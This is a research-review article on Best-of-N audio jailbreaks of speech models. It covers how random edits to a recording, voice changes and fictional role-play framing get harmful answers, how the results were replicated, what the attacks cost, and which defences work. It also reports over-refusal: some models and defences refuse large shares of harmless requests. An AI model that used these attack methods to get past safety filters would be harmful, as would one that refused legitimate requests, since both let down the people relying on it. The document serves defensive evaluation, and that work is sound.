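An edit that worked on many requests would save an attacker a lot of effort, but Hughes and colleagues found none among the 480 they tried on all 159 requests. The best edit worked on only five.

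Even those five successes may be luck. The researchers later drew on this test for a dataset containing 902 successes, an average of about two for each of the 480 edits if all the successes came from one model. If every edit were equally good, the best one would still get roughly five to seven by chance. The test is therefore no evidence that any edit works better than the others across requests in general.

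They also ran three searches for a universal edit. In the manual one, they took the two best values of each change, such as two speeds and two pitches, and tried every combination of two to six changes. They tuned these on 175 recordings: 75 plain requests and 100 that used jailbreak wording from two earlier text attacks. The best combinations helped on those recordings but had a negligible effect on another 175. Across all requests, the best combination succeeded 5% of the time on Gemini Flash and 8% on Gemini Pro.

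The other two searches, the automated ones described earlier, also failed. One built up an edit one change at a time, and its better version tested 50 candidates per round. On new requests, the edits found by most versions of this search did worse than the unedited recordings. Applying changes to only part of a recording didn't help either.

Universal audio jailbreaks are possible despite these failures. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) optimised sounds against the open model Qwen-Audio and achieved success rates of at least 73% on requests not used in the optimisation. In the version for a weaker attacker, sounds optimised on five requests also worked on others, while those optimised on one had a success rate near zero.

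*I am bad* (2025) also found universal jailbreaks by optimising audio against an open model. When the optimiser could make audible changes, the resulting sound encoded a snippet of negative or sinister first-person speech. Degrading the sound did not reliably stop these jailbreaks, whereas a 10% change in speed made most Best-of-N recordings fail. Optimisation can add a message to the audio, which a random change in pitch or volume cannot do.

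### Looking for patterns in the edits that worked

Hughes and colleagues found no link between the edits that worked on Gemini Flash and the topics of the requests. They sorted the successful edits into five groups with similar settings, then checked whether the requests in each group had similar topics. A link would have let an attacker choose edits in advance, for example by slowing the speech for questions about hacking if that worked best for them.

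The successful edits seemed to form clusters. The researchers suggest that models are more vulnerable when a recording differs more from their training audio. The clusters are weak evidence, because the researchers used k-means, which divides any set of points into however many groups the user specifies.

They next used Whisper's encoder to compare successes with failures. For each request, they took all the successes among the 480 edits and an equal number of randomly chosen failures, 1,804 recordings in all. In the encoder's output, the successes and failures were completely mixed together, both across all requests and within the individual requests they examined.

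Finally, they trained two standard kinds of classifier on 70% of the data to predict success from an edit's six settings and Whisper's description of the original recording. They tested the classifiers on the rest and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

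The AUC was 0.65 with all the information, 0.68 without the description of the original recording, and lowest without the settings of the edit. The settings therefore help predict which tries will succeed, but only a little. Knowing which request was in the recording could hardly help, because each request contributed as many successes as failures.

Hughes and colleagues take these scores to mean that edits have little predictive value, but luck limits how well any classifier could do. In the invented mix, someone who knew the exact p of every edit would still reach an AUC of only about 0.63, because most successes and nearly all failures come from the same weak edits. The limit for real edits depends on their actual mix, but 0.65 could be close to the best possible score. Training on each recording's measured reliability instead of a single success or failure would remove much of this noise.

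The researchers also had Gemini Flash describe how successful and unsuccessful recordings sounded, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarise the differences. Gemini more often described the successful ones as robotic, monotone and free of background noise. The last description is doubtful because every edit adds three background sounds. In a similar test with text, the models identified no difference between prompts that worked and prompts that failed.

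### Refusals that change between identical runs

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found the same instability in text models even when the prompts were not edited. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at several temperatures. An automated grader labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1 alone, the label changed across five identical runs for 13–24% of the requests.

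For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict of five runs for 90.3% of the requests. But the majority verdict is a poor guide to Best-of-N. A model that refuses each request in most runs can still have a high attack success rate, because one harmful answer in thousands is enough.

Larsen also estimated that an attacker would need a median of two tries, but only across the 13% of cases in which a model had fully complied at least once in 20 runs. This estimate has the same kind of selection effect as the replay test, because it leaves out nearly all the requests that would take hundreds or thousands of tries. Copyright requests, which Hughes and colleagues excluded, were by far the least stable.

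Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, and none of their three graders counted any answer as harmful. They then asked each request 100 times in its original wording at temperature 0.8. A grader that checked whether answers were specific and convincing counted 50% of the requests as successes. One that only looked for refusal phrases counted 100%, although some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

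Even without random sampling, identical runs can differ because of rounding. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), models always chose the most probable token, yet only 12–58% of their answers were identical between runs. Refusal verdicts changed in 1.0–4.3% of cases, but changes to and from refusal nearly cancelled out. A model's overall refusal rate can therefore stay about the same between runs while individual results change.

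Whole attacks also vary from run to run. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran an optimised text attack three times with different random seeds. The requests it succeeded on overlapped only partly between runs, with an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean the same requests every time. Grading the same answers twice gave a correlation of 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack and the model rather than the grader.

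In models that write out their reasoning before answering, much of the variation between answers arises during the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that holding the reasoning constant reduced the variation in the harmfulness of answers to the same request by 38% to 93% across four models. An attacker who resends a recording to such a model gets new reasoning each time, and so another chance that the model will comply.

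### Attackers, testers and blocklists

Low reliability is a minor problem for an attacker who wants one question answered, because they need the answer only once and can save it. It matters more to anyone who wants to share a working recording, since the next person to use it will probably get a refusal. Playing the file through a loudspeaker would probably make it even less likely to work, because that changes the sound far more than regenerating the file does.

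A developer learns very little from replaying a reported jailbreak only once. The table shows the chance that at least one replay works if the original jailbreak was genuine. The middle column uses the invented mix, and the last column assumes that every recording has the average reliability of 15%.

| Number of replays | Strong and weak edits | Every recording at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
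| 10 | 41% | 80% |
| 20 | 52% | 96% |
| 50 | 74% | over 99% |
| 100 | 90% | over 99% |

Ten replays would miss more than half of the genuine reports, because most of the recordings in the mix work only 2% of the time. A tester who relied on the average success rate would expect ten replays to confirm most of those reports.

Repeated sampling is nevertheless the right approach. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent 90 safety-related prompts to four text models up to 100 times each. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts than in a test with three samples. Estimates of how often the models failed stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. A recording that works 2% of the time needs more samples than that, because there is a 36% chance that none of 50 replays would work.

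Companies that reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses often want the weaknesses to be reproducible. OpenAI (2026) set a 50% reproducibility threshold in its Safety Bug Bounty for reports of prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker hijacks an AI agent working for someone else. The programme excludes jailbreaks, so the threshold doesn't apply to Best-of-N recordings, but at least 70% of the successful recordings for Gemini Flash would fall short of it.

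A tester should keep the audio file, not just the six settings, since regenerating the file can change the result. After a developer changes the model, a few refusals don't show that the change worked. It takes about 300 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that a recording's reliability is below 1%, and even that is weak evidence about other edits. Running the whole attack again with new edits and the same N is a better test.

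Blocking recordings known to have worked does little to prevent further attacks, for the same reason. A filter that looks for exact copies would miss a regenerated file that sounds identical. A looser filter could catch close variants, but most of those no longer have an advantage over other edits, and the attacker's next success will probably come from a quite different edit.

A blocklist is also impractical because so many edits work. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) repeated the text attack on Llama 3 8B with 795,000 edited prompts, and an automated grader counted 26,946 of them as successes. Their filter has a language model judge whether each incoming prompt is dangerous or an attempted jailbreak, instead of relying on a list of these prompts. It blocked at least 99.8% of a random sample of 1,000 successes.

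## Has the attack been repeated on other and newer models?

Other groups have since tried random audio edits on 20 speech models that the 2024 experiments did not cover. The edits raised the attack success rate on all 20, by 1 to more than 90 percentage points. None of these tests repeats the 2024 method exactly. The only commercial models tested were GPT-4o's audio version and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and both have successors.

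### Ten open models with 20 tries

For their May 2026 test, Feng and colleagues at National Taiwan University used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Twenty tries with edits to the waveform raised the average success rate on ten open models from 7.1% to 22.3%. The researchers also tested varying the synthetic speaker, again with 20 tries, and rewriting the request as fiction, with a single try.

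| Model | Unedited | 20 waveform edits | 20 speaker changes | Fiction, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 62% | 55% | 5% |
| Voxtral Small (24B) | 19% | 40% | 66% | 86% |
| MiDashengLM | 13% | 37% | 60% | 52% |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7% | 34% | 59% | 35% |
| Voxtral Mini (3B) | 6% | 24% | 53% | 75% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2% | 13% | 53% | 20% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1% | 6% | 12% | 9% |
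| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 3% | 32% | 12% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 3% | 44% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 0% | 1% | 24% | 45% |
| Average | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 37.6% |

Waveform edits mostly helped the attack on models that already answered some unedited requests. The share of requests answered rose by 18 to 40 percentage points for the five models that had answered at least 6% of the unedited requests, and by 1 to 11 points for the five that had answered 2% or fewer. With no randomness in the models' choice of words, twenty mild edits apparently worked only on requests the models were already close to answering.

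Model size does not explain the differences. Qwen3-Omni, the largest model, was the most resistant to waveform edits, while Voxtral Small, the second largest, was among the weakest. MOSS-Audio 4B resisted every attack fairly well, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests, so its low attack success rates are partly due to over-refusal.

The low success rates for waveform edits are weak evidence of how an attacker who tried many more edits would do. If all 19 edits fail on a request, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 15% of such edits would work on it. Most of the successes in the 2024 experiments came from requests where each attempt had a much lower chance of working than that.

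### Changing the speaker instead of the recording

The speaker changes worked better than waveform edits on nine of the ten models. For each try, Feng and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read the request in one of 3,780 combinations of language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate, chosen at random. The success rate rose from 2% to 53% on Phi-4-multimodal and from 0% to 44% on Fun-Audio-Chat. The successful recordings were spread over many languages, accents and emotions, so no single kind of speaker accounts for the result.

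In a trial, Whisper transcribed 40 recordings in each of the ten languages. Depending on the language, 36 to 40 recordings stayed within the transcription error limit set for that language. The main experiment replaced any recording that exceeded its limit.

The comparison with waveform edits mixes changes in sound with changes in wording, because about 90% of the randomly chosen recordings were in a language other than English. A model might refuse a request in English but answer its translation, even when both are given as text. The experiment has no English-only version, so it can't separate the effect of translation from the effects of accent, emotion and age.

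*JALMBench* tested 12 other speech models and found that, with one try per request, translation from English into any of nine languages lowered the average success rate from 22.1% to between 6.5% and 18.9%. But on Qwen2-Audio, Portuguese raised the rate from 7.3% to 27.2%, and Korean raised it to 25.2%. An attacker who can try many languages needs only one that works, so switching languages can still help.

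### A fictional framing, without repeated tries

For the fictional version, a language model rewrote each request as a role-play with a part for the speech model. A single try succeeded on 37.6% of requests on average, well above the rate for 20 waveform edits. On Qwen3-Omni and both Voxtral models, the success rate was also higher than for 20 speaker changes.

Like the audio edits, the fictional framing did not help on every model. On Audio Flamingo 3, it succeeded on 5% of requests, compared with 22% for the plain recordings. Two other rewordings, one using conventional text-jailbreak language and one burying the request among harmless tasks, averaged 17.6% and 16.5%.

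A developer who tests only for random edits would therefore miss fictional framing, an attack that takes less effort. The two can also be combined, since a spoken jailbreak prefix made random edits succeed in far fewer attempts in the 2024 experiments. Feng and colleagues did not try fictional framing together with edits.

### What the extra tries cost

Preparing, sending and grading one plain request took 3.3 seconds on average. Running up to 20 waveform edits took 58.5 seconds, nearly 18 times as long. Dividing each figure by the matching success rate gives the time spent per successful request.

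| Attack | Time per request | Success rate | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.3 s | 7.1% | 47 s |
| Fictional framing | 11.9 s | 37.6% | 32 s |
| 20 speaker changes | 74.8 s | 45.8% | 163 s |
| 20 waveform edits | 58.5 s | 22.3% | 262 s |

Waveform edits ranked worst. They succeeded on some requests where a plain recording failed, but each of those extra successes took about six minutes of processing. Feng and colleagues conclude that success rates alone can overstate how practical an attack is. They regard the fictional framing as the most practical threat and the speaker changes as a better test of the worst case.

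Editing the audio took more than half of the 58.5 seconds. The program edited one recording at a time, but an attacker could prepare the copies in advance or on several machines, and reuse them on any number of models. The measured time therefore depends heavily on the researchers' set-up. It also leaves out obstacles that matter more on a commercial service, such as request limits and the risk of losing an account.

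*JALMBench* found that attacks with success rates above 60% typically needed at least 100 seconds per request, which it calls impractical in the real world. That is reasonable for an attack that has to work during a live conversation, but much less convincing for an attacker who wants one harmful answer and can leave a program running. Even 7,200 tries would take about six hours at the pace of the 20-try test.

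### Twelve models with 600 tries

*JALMBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, contains the closest later repeat of the original attack. It followed the settings of Hughes and colleagues, with the same six components, and made 600 edited copies of each of 246 requests. The average success rate across 12 models rose from about 22% with unedited recordings to 88.9%.

| Model | Unedited | Up to 600 edits |
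|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 99.6% |
| SALMONN | 38.6% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 97.6% |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 85.4% |
| DiVA | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 3.3% | 65.4% |

(A summary table elsewhere in the paper gives 54.2% under the Best-of-N heading. Its columns seem to be out of order, because the detailed results give that figure for a different attack.)

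A low attack success rate on unedited recordings was a poor predictor of how well a model would resist edited ones. GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash both refused nearly everything at first, but after 600 edits the attack's success rates on them differed by 32 percentage points. Successful attacks took about 58 tries on average.

The models in this test also chose their most probable words, so if the grading is sound, the audio edits caused nearly all of the successes. This result is more striking than the 2024 one, in which the attack succeeded noticeably less often when Hughes and colleagues removed the models' randomness.

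The grading is somewhat doubtful, though. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. An answer can get a 4 if it contains prohibited content but does not directly give the user what they asked for. Repeated tries also increase the chance of a false success. If one in 1,000 refusals were wrongly scored as a success, 45% of requests that were refused all 600 times would still appear to succeed. At one in 10,000, 6% would.

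People checked 180 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on three, all of which it had wrongly flagged as harmful. The sample contained one success and one failure for each model under each type of input, so only 12 of the flagged answers came from Best-of-N. Twelve answers are too few to establish how much of the 88.9% reflects answers that were actually harmful.

### Why the success rates cannot be compared

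The set-ups differ too much to rank the models by these figures. The 22.3% for the open models of 2026 therefore doesn't show that they are safer than Gemini 1.5 Pro was at 59%. The table lists the original experiments, *JALMBench* and the test by Feng and colleagues, in that order, and identifies them by their number of tries.

| | N = 7,200 (2024) | N = 600 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 159 | 246 | 100 |
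| Source of requests | HarmBench | four collections | JailbreakBench |
| Voices | human | synthetic | synthetic |
| Edits | six components | the same six | milder, with echo, filters and compression |
| Model's choice of words | random | most probable | most probable |
| Grader | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, different scale | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
| Check by people | every success | a sample | a sample |

The difference between 20 and 600 tries is enough to rule out a direct comparison of the two tests. They also have no models in common, and the 20-try test covered only open models.

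The use of synthetic voices probably matters less. Six people recorded all 246 requests for *JALMBench*. Without edits, their recordings succeeded 21.5% of the time and the synthetic ones 22.1%. This comparison does not show that edits work equally well on both kinds of voice.

The grader used in the 20-try test, a safety model from OpenAI, agreed well with people on a sample of answers (a kappa of 0.86). The low success rates on some models also suggest that it raised few false alarms. If it had wrongly flagged one refusal in 100, about 18 of the 100 requests would have appeared to succeed on each model, but only one did on Qwen3-Omni. False alarms may still have been more common on models that gave stranger answers.

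Qwen2-Audio's results vary fourfold between studies even without an attack, which shows how much the set-up matters. The model answered 4.2% of unedited requests in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, July 2026), 7.3% in *JALMBench*, and 16.8% in *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025).

Reported success rates vary even more for Best-of-N. Qian and Li ran the attack with about 7,000 edits, and it succeeded on 41.0% of requests on Qwen2-Audio and 13.2% on GPT-4o Audio. In the 600-try benchmark, the rates were 85.4% and 65.4%, with less than a tenth as many tries. Qian and Li's rates were also lower than in the original experiments, which they attribute to stricter grading. An answer counted as a success only if at least two of three automated judges called it harmful and it had more than 50 tokens of substantive content.

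Stricter grading may well be the main reason the rate is lower, but the 13.2% figure is puzzling because no whole number of successes out of the 95 requests in the main comparison rounds to it. Qian and Li give only percentages for this attack, so a reader cannot tell what the denominator was. The result is a good reason to distrust the highest published rates, but it is not reliable enough to replace them.

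### Chosen changes and random search

Other audio benchmarks measure how much a particular change in the sound affects refusals. Cheng and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, applied 20 chosen edits one at a time, such as doubling the volume or raising the pitch by four semitones. They tried each edited recording once. No edit raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o Audio by more than 1.7 percentage points. On one version of SALMONN, an open model, background noise from machines raised it by 28.6 points.

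They then combined the changes into 32 fixed edits and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. The success rate rose from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o Audio, from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio and from 31.6% to 85.1% for a smaller SALMONN model. This is close to a Best-of-N attack with N = 32, except that the edits came from a fixed list instead of being drawn at random. The models kept their default settings, which usually include some randomness, so part of the gain may come from asking 32 times rather than from the edits.

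*JALMBench* allows a cleaner comparison because it includes 18 chosen edits of the same kinds. With the same requests and grader, the chosen edits succeeded on 5.7% of requests on GPT-4o Audio and 9.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, far below the rates for 600 random edits. The random attack had more tries and more changes per try, and the gap does not show which mattered more, but it does show that a model can pass a test of chosen edits and still fail badly under random search.

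Qian and Li kept the words the same and varied only how a synthetic voice delivered them. They used six fixed deliveries, with one try each, on 95 requests to Qwen2-Audio:

| Delivery | Requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Panicked | 38 |
| Angry | 35 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding | 29 |
| Whispered | 28 |
| Any of the six | 44 |

Without the commanding delivery, which used a different voice, the total was 40. Emotional wording in a neutral voice succeeded on only 11 requests. Three people also each recorded 20 of the requests in a panicked tone, and 25 of the 60 recordings worked, a similar share to the synthetic ones. On GPT-4o Audio, at least one of the six deliveries succeeded on 15 requests.

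At face value, six well-chosen deliveries did slightly better than 7,000 random edits under the same grader, which would make random search a very inefficient way to attack these models. But the effect of speed conflicts with earlier work on the same model, Qwen2-Audio. The fast delivery was about 1.6 times the neutral speed and raised success by 29 percentage points. When Cheng and colleagues sped up recordings by a factor of 1.5, success rose by only about 1 point.

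The two groups used different requests and graders, and speech synthesised at a fast pace sounds different from a finished recording that software has sped up. These differences might explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. To avoid helping attackers, Qian and Li have not released their recordings or code, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve.

### What developers publish about current voice models

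OpenAI and Google have both released voice models since these tests, but their published safety documents contain no comparable result. The most detailed document is OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-Live-1 and its smaller version. On synthetic spoken requests about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safety, compared with 0.63 for the older Advanced Voice Mode. On prompts taken from real conversations, the scores were 0.97 and 0.74 respectively.

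Part of that improvement may come from how OpenAI selected the test cases. It built the test from real conversations, focusing on cases that the older models had handled badly, which lowers those models' scores. The description also mentions transcribing users' audio before generating a response, so it is unclear whether the new model received the original audio in that test.

A score from single tries cannot predict the outcome of a Best-of-N attack. Suppose a model scores 0.97, meaning 3% of its answers are unsafe. If every prompt has a 3% chance of an unsafe answer on each try, 95% of prompts will produce at least one in 100 tries. If 3% of prompts always produce unsafe answers and the rest never do, the attack will still succeed on only 3% of prompts after 100 tries.

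OpenAI also had testers attack the models without the outer safety systems, and lists "audio-specific perturbations" among the areas they covered. It concludes that its fixes held up in later rounds. The card doesn't give a success rate for those perturbations or describe a test that sends many edited copies of one request.

Anyone repeating the 2024 attack on GPT-4o would now probably target GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI introduced to developers in May 2026 (*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*). That model can reason before it speaks, so it may respond differently than GPT-4o did.

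Google publishes less about safety in speech. In March, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reported scores for conversation, reasoning about audio and the use of outside tools. It describes the types of safety evaluation in general terms and refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model the voice version is based on. It gives no figures for refusals of spoken requests, with or without edits. An August card from Google DeepMind (2026) for the Gemini 3.5 translation and transcription models also refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for details of the safety evaluation.

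## What protects a voice model from someone who can keep trying?

Most defences make each try less likely to succeed. Suppose a defence cuts the per-try success probability p of every request to a tenth of its former value. The attacker then needs about ten times as many tries for the same result, because for small p

1 − (1 − p/10)^(10N) ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^N

On the log-log axes used for the power law, the curve moves to the right and keeps its slope. In the formula −ln(S) = aN^(−b), the constant a rises by a factor of 10^b and b stays the same.

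A limit on the number of tries instead stops the curve at that N. A defence could also lower the slope b, so that the attacker gains less from each tenfold increase in tries. The table applies these changes to the invented attack used earlier to explain the power law. The halved-slope column assumes that the defence has no effect at N = 100.

| Tries the attacker is willing to make | No defence | Every p cut tenfold | Slope halved | Limit of 100 tries |
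|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 79% | 67% | 59% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 88% | 79% | 67% | 30% |

At 100 tries, the tenfold cut looks far better than the halved slope. The two are equally effective at 10,000 tries, and beyond that the halved slope protects more requests. A developer who tested with only 100 tries would therefore choose the weaker defense against a very persistent attacker. The limit holds the rate at 30% for as long as the developer can enforce it, and adding the tenfold cut lowers the rate to 12%.

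A defence must have its largest effect on the requests that are already hard if it is to lower the slope. Squaring every p would halve the slope b. A request that succeeded once in 100 tries would succeed once in 10,000, and one that succeeded once in 1,000 would succeed once in a million. Two independent safeguards that were equally likely to fail on a given request would have this effect, but real safeguards may often fail together.

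Feng, Liu and colleagues, who developed the SABER forecasting method, turned their formula around to estimate how many tries an attacker needs for a target success rate:

tries needed ≈ n × ((1 − success at n) / (1 − target))^(1/α)

Here n is the number of tries already measured, and α takes the place of b. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4, it needs about 3,200 tries to reach 90%. If α is 0.2, it needs about 102,000. In three tests on text models, the researchers used 200 tries per request to predict how many tries an attack would need to reach 95%. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

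A developer could use such estimates to choose a limit, but *Escaping Alignment* argues that the slope may change at larger N. The tenfold rule for p doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breaking is training that disrupts the internal states that lead a model to give harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues attacked a Llama 3 model trained this way with 10,000 edited text prompts per request and succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model. They also attacked Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences. After they adjusted its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), the attack succeeded on 67% of requests.

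The researchers said in online comments that circuit breaking had lowered the curve and also changed its slope "a bit". They contrasted this with earlier work, where training on examples of another text attack had moved the curve without changing its slope.

This is weak evidence that the slope changed. The baseline is ordinary Llama 3, the exception to the power law, so it may not have a single slope to compare with. Hughes and colleagues tested circuit breaking only on text.

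### An audio guard and a defensive prompt

The best direct evidence on audio comes from the 20-try test on ten open speech models. Feng, Liang and colleagues repeated their attacks with each of two defences in place. One was VoiceShield, a separate guard classifier built on Whisper that checks each recording before the speech model receives it. The other was a system prompt telling the model to be careful about harmful requests.

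| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Conventional jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Fictional framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request buried among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 waveform edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| 20 speaker changes | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

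VoiceShield stopped nearly all the attacks that used well-known jailbreak wording, but it did little against repeated tries. It lowered the success rate of waveform edits by 3.4 percentage points and that of speaker changes by 1.7. It also raised the refusal rate for benign requests by 13.6 points, which makes it a bad trade for a service mainly worried about Best-of-N attacks.

The guard was at least quick, adding 0.14 seconds to each request. When it blocked a request, the speech model didn't have to generate an answer. For requests that ended in refusal on every model, the average time fell from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds.

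The defensive prompt worked much better. It cut the success rate of waveform edits to a tenth of what it had been, and that of speaker changes to about a fifth, but with it the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Repeated attempts still helped the attacker. With the prompt, a plain recording succeeded on 0.3% of requests, compared with 2.2% for 20 waveform edits and 9.8% for 20 speaker changes.

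Twenty tries are too few to show whether the prompt changed the slope of the curve or only shifted it. Feng and colleagues didn't test the defences together or test any commercial service. They also review cleaning up the incoming audio, for example by adding faint noise to mask an optimised disturbance, but don't test it. Noise that only turns one random edit into another would leave the attacker's average chance of success about the same.

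Developers may be able to recover some of the lost usefulness. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often speech models refuse requests that only sound harmful. These refusals fell when a prompt told the model to reason about the background sounds and the spoken words together before deciding. Steering, which shifts a model's internal states directly, also reduced them somewhat in tests on three open speech models, but it could make the models refuse fewer harmful requests too.

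### How a fixed filter wears down

A filter that stops nearly every try can still fail against someone who makes 100. In text experiments published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues made 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. On the model Gemma 2 9B, a separate filter stopped 95.6% of single tries, yet the attacker got harmful answers to 10 of the requests. They also tested a self-check, in which the model judges the request while writing its answer. It stopped 99.8% of tries, but the attacker still got harmful answers to 12 requests.

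The average failure rates don't show how the failures were spread across requests. If the filter had been equally likely to fail on every request, its 4.4% failure rate would have let the attacker succeed on about 99 of the 100. The failures must therefore have come from a small number of requests. For the self-check, equal chances would have given the attacker about 18 successes, much closer to the actual 12. A developer who compared only the averages would think the self-check was more than 20 times as good as the filter.

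Varying the prompt also helps the attacker. With a filter protecting Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 13 requests by sending the same prompt 100 times, and on 57 by sending 100 different versions. A fixed filter always gives the same verdict on the same input, so the attacker needs a new version to get another chance to get past it.

One possible defence is to reduce the versions to a common form before filtering. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the original attack's text versions by standardising capitals, spacing and character codes, but no two versions became identical. Transcription should work better for speech, since mildly edited copies produce almost the same transcript. A filter that recognised the request in one transcript would probably recognise it in nearly all of them.

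A transcript leaves out tone and background sounds, so *AudioGuard* (2026) uses one component to check the sound and another to transcribe the speech and check the text. Strong edits may also cause enough transcription errors to make the text vary somewhat between attempts.

Zhang and colleagues recommend screening the request in a separate call with no randomness. In a self-check, the model produces the verdict and the answer together, so an attacker who resends an identical prompt gets a new verdict as well as a new answer. They measured how this choice affects attacks, but not how much a separate call adds to delay, computing or refusals of harmless requests.

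### Checking the answer

Edits can change how a request sounds in many ways, but an answer that helps the attacker must still contain the harmful information. A filter can check the answer for that information however the recording sounded.

How much an output filter helps depends on the pattern of its mistakes. If it misses one harmful answer in 100 at random, the attacker needs about 100 times as many tries, which only shifts the curve of success rate against number of tries. If it catches every useful answer to a particular request, that request never succeeds, and the curve levels off below 100%. The Best-of-N researchers predicted that filters on inputs and outputs would change the slope significantly.

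*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a system that finds new jailbreaks of text models by checking the models' answers. The system first screens the answers with OpenAI's moderation service, which uses few resources and removes most harmless conversations. In the remaining conversations, it separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it on ten other harmful requests to see whether it works reliably. This test would probably miss a Best-of-N recording, because successful edits rarely work again and hardly ever carry over to other requests.

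The main audio experiments don't show how well answer checks work, because Feng and colleagues didn't test any and Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter. According to its system card, OpenAI's current voice product, GPT-Live, checks both sides of a conversation as it unfolds and can interrupt the model, play a safety message or end the call. OpenAI's testers attacked the models without these protections, so the card doesn't show how much the protections help.

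Timing the check is harder with speech. A text service can hold back an answer until the check finishes, so the user sees none of an answer that fails. OpenAI's guidance for developers describes doing this for users who may be breaking its rules. A voice service that waits leaves a silence in the conversation, while one that starts speaking at once may speak part of a harmful answer before it stops.

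The check also has to cover what the user hears. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that two or three times in about two weeks of testing, GPT-Realtime-2 spoke nonsense that didn't appear in the logged transcript. This is a single unconfirmed report about harmless speech. If the fault is real, a filter that reads only the transcript would sometimes check the wrong words.

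Any filter can be made stricter, but there is a tradeoff. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models, so that the filters also block some requests that are only close to harmful ones. Anthropic acknowledges that this blocks more harmless requests.

### Longer reasoning

A developer can let a reasoning model think for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether this protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025). Longer thinking helped most where the rules were clear. When an attacker planted instructions in an arithmetic problem and the model had been told to ignore them, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model thought for longer.

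Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that more reasoning helps against requests for harmful information. An automated attacker rewrote each request after every refusal and succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. They attribute this to ambiguity, because a rewritten request may no longer show any harmful purpose, and answering it may be within the rules. That explanation doesn't apply to Best-of-N audio, where the wording stays the same, so the result is only weak evidence about whether more reasoning protects against random edits.

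In one experiment, 40 people tried to break o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, with the middle levels between 15.6 and 16.8. Doubling the number of attempts is a nuisance for a person who has to invent each one, but a program that edits recordings only has to run for twice as long.

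The Best-of-N researchers later tried their text attack on o1-mini and succeeded on 69% of requests in 3,000 tries, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o Mini. o1-mini's reasoning may explain some of that gap, but the two models also differ in other ways.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in 12 open models. They varied the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every length. Longer reasoning did harm when users could read it, because it more often contained material that the final answer left out.

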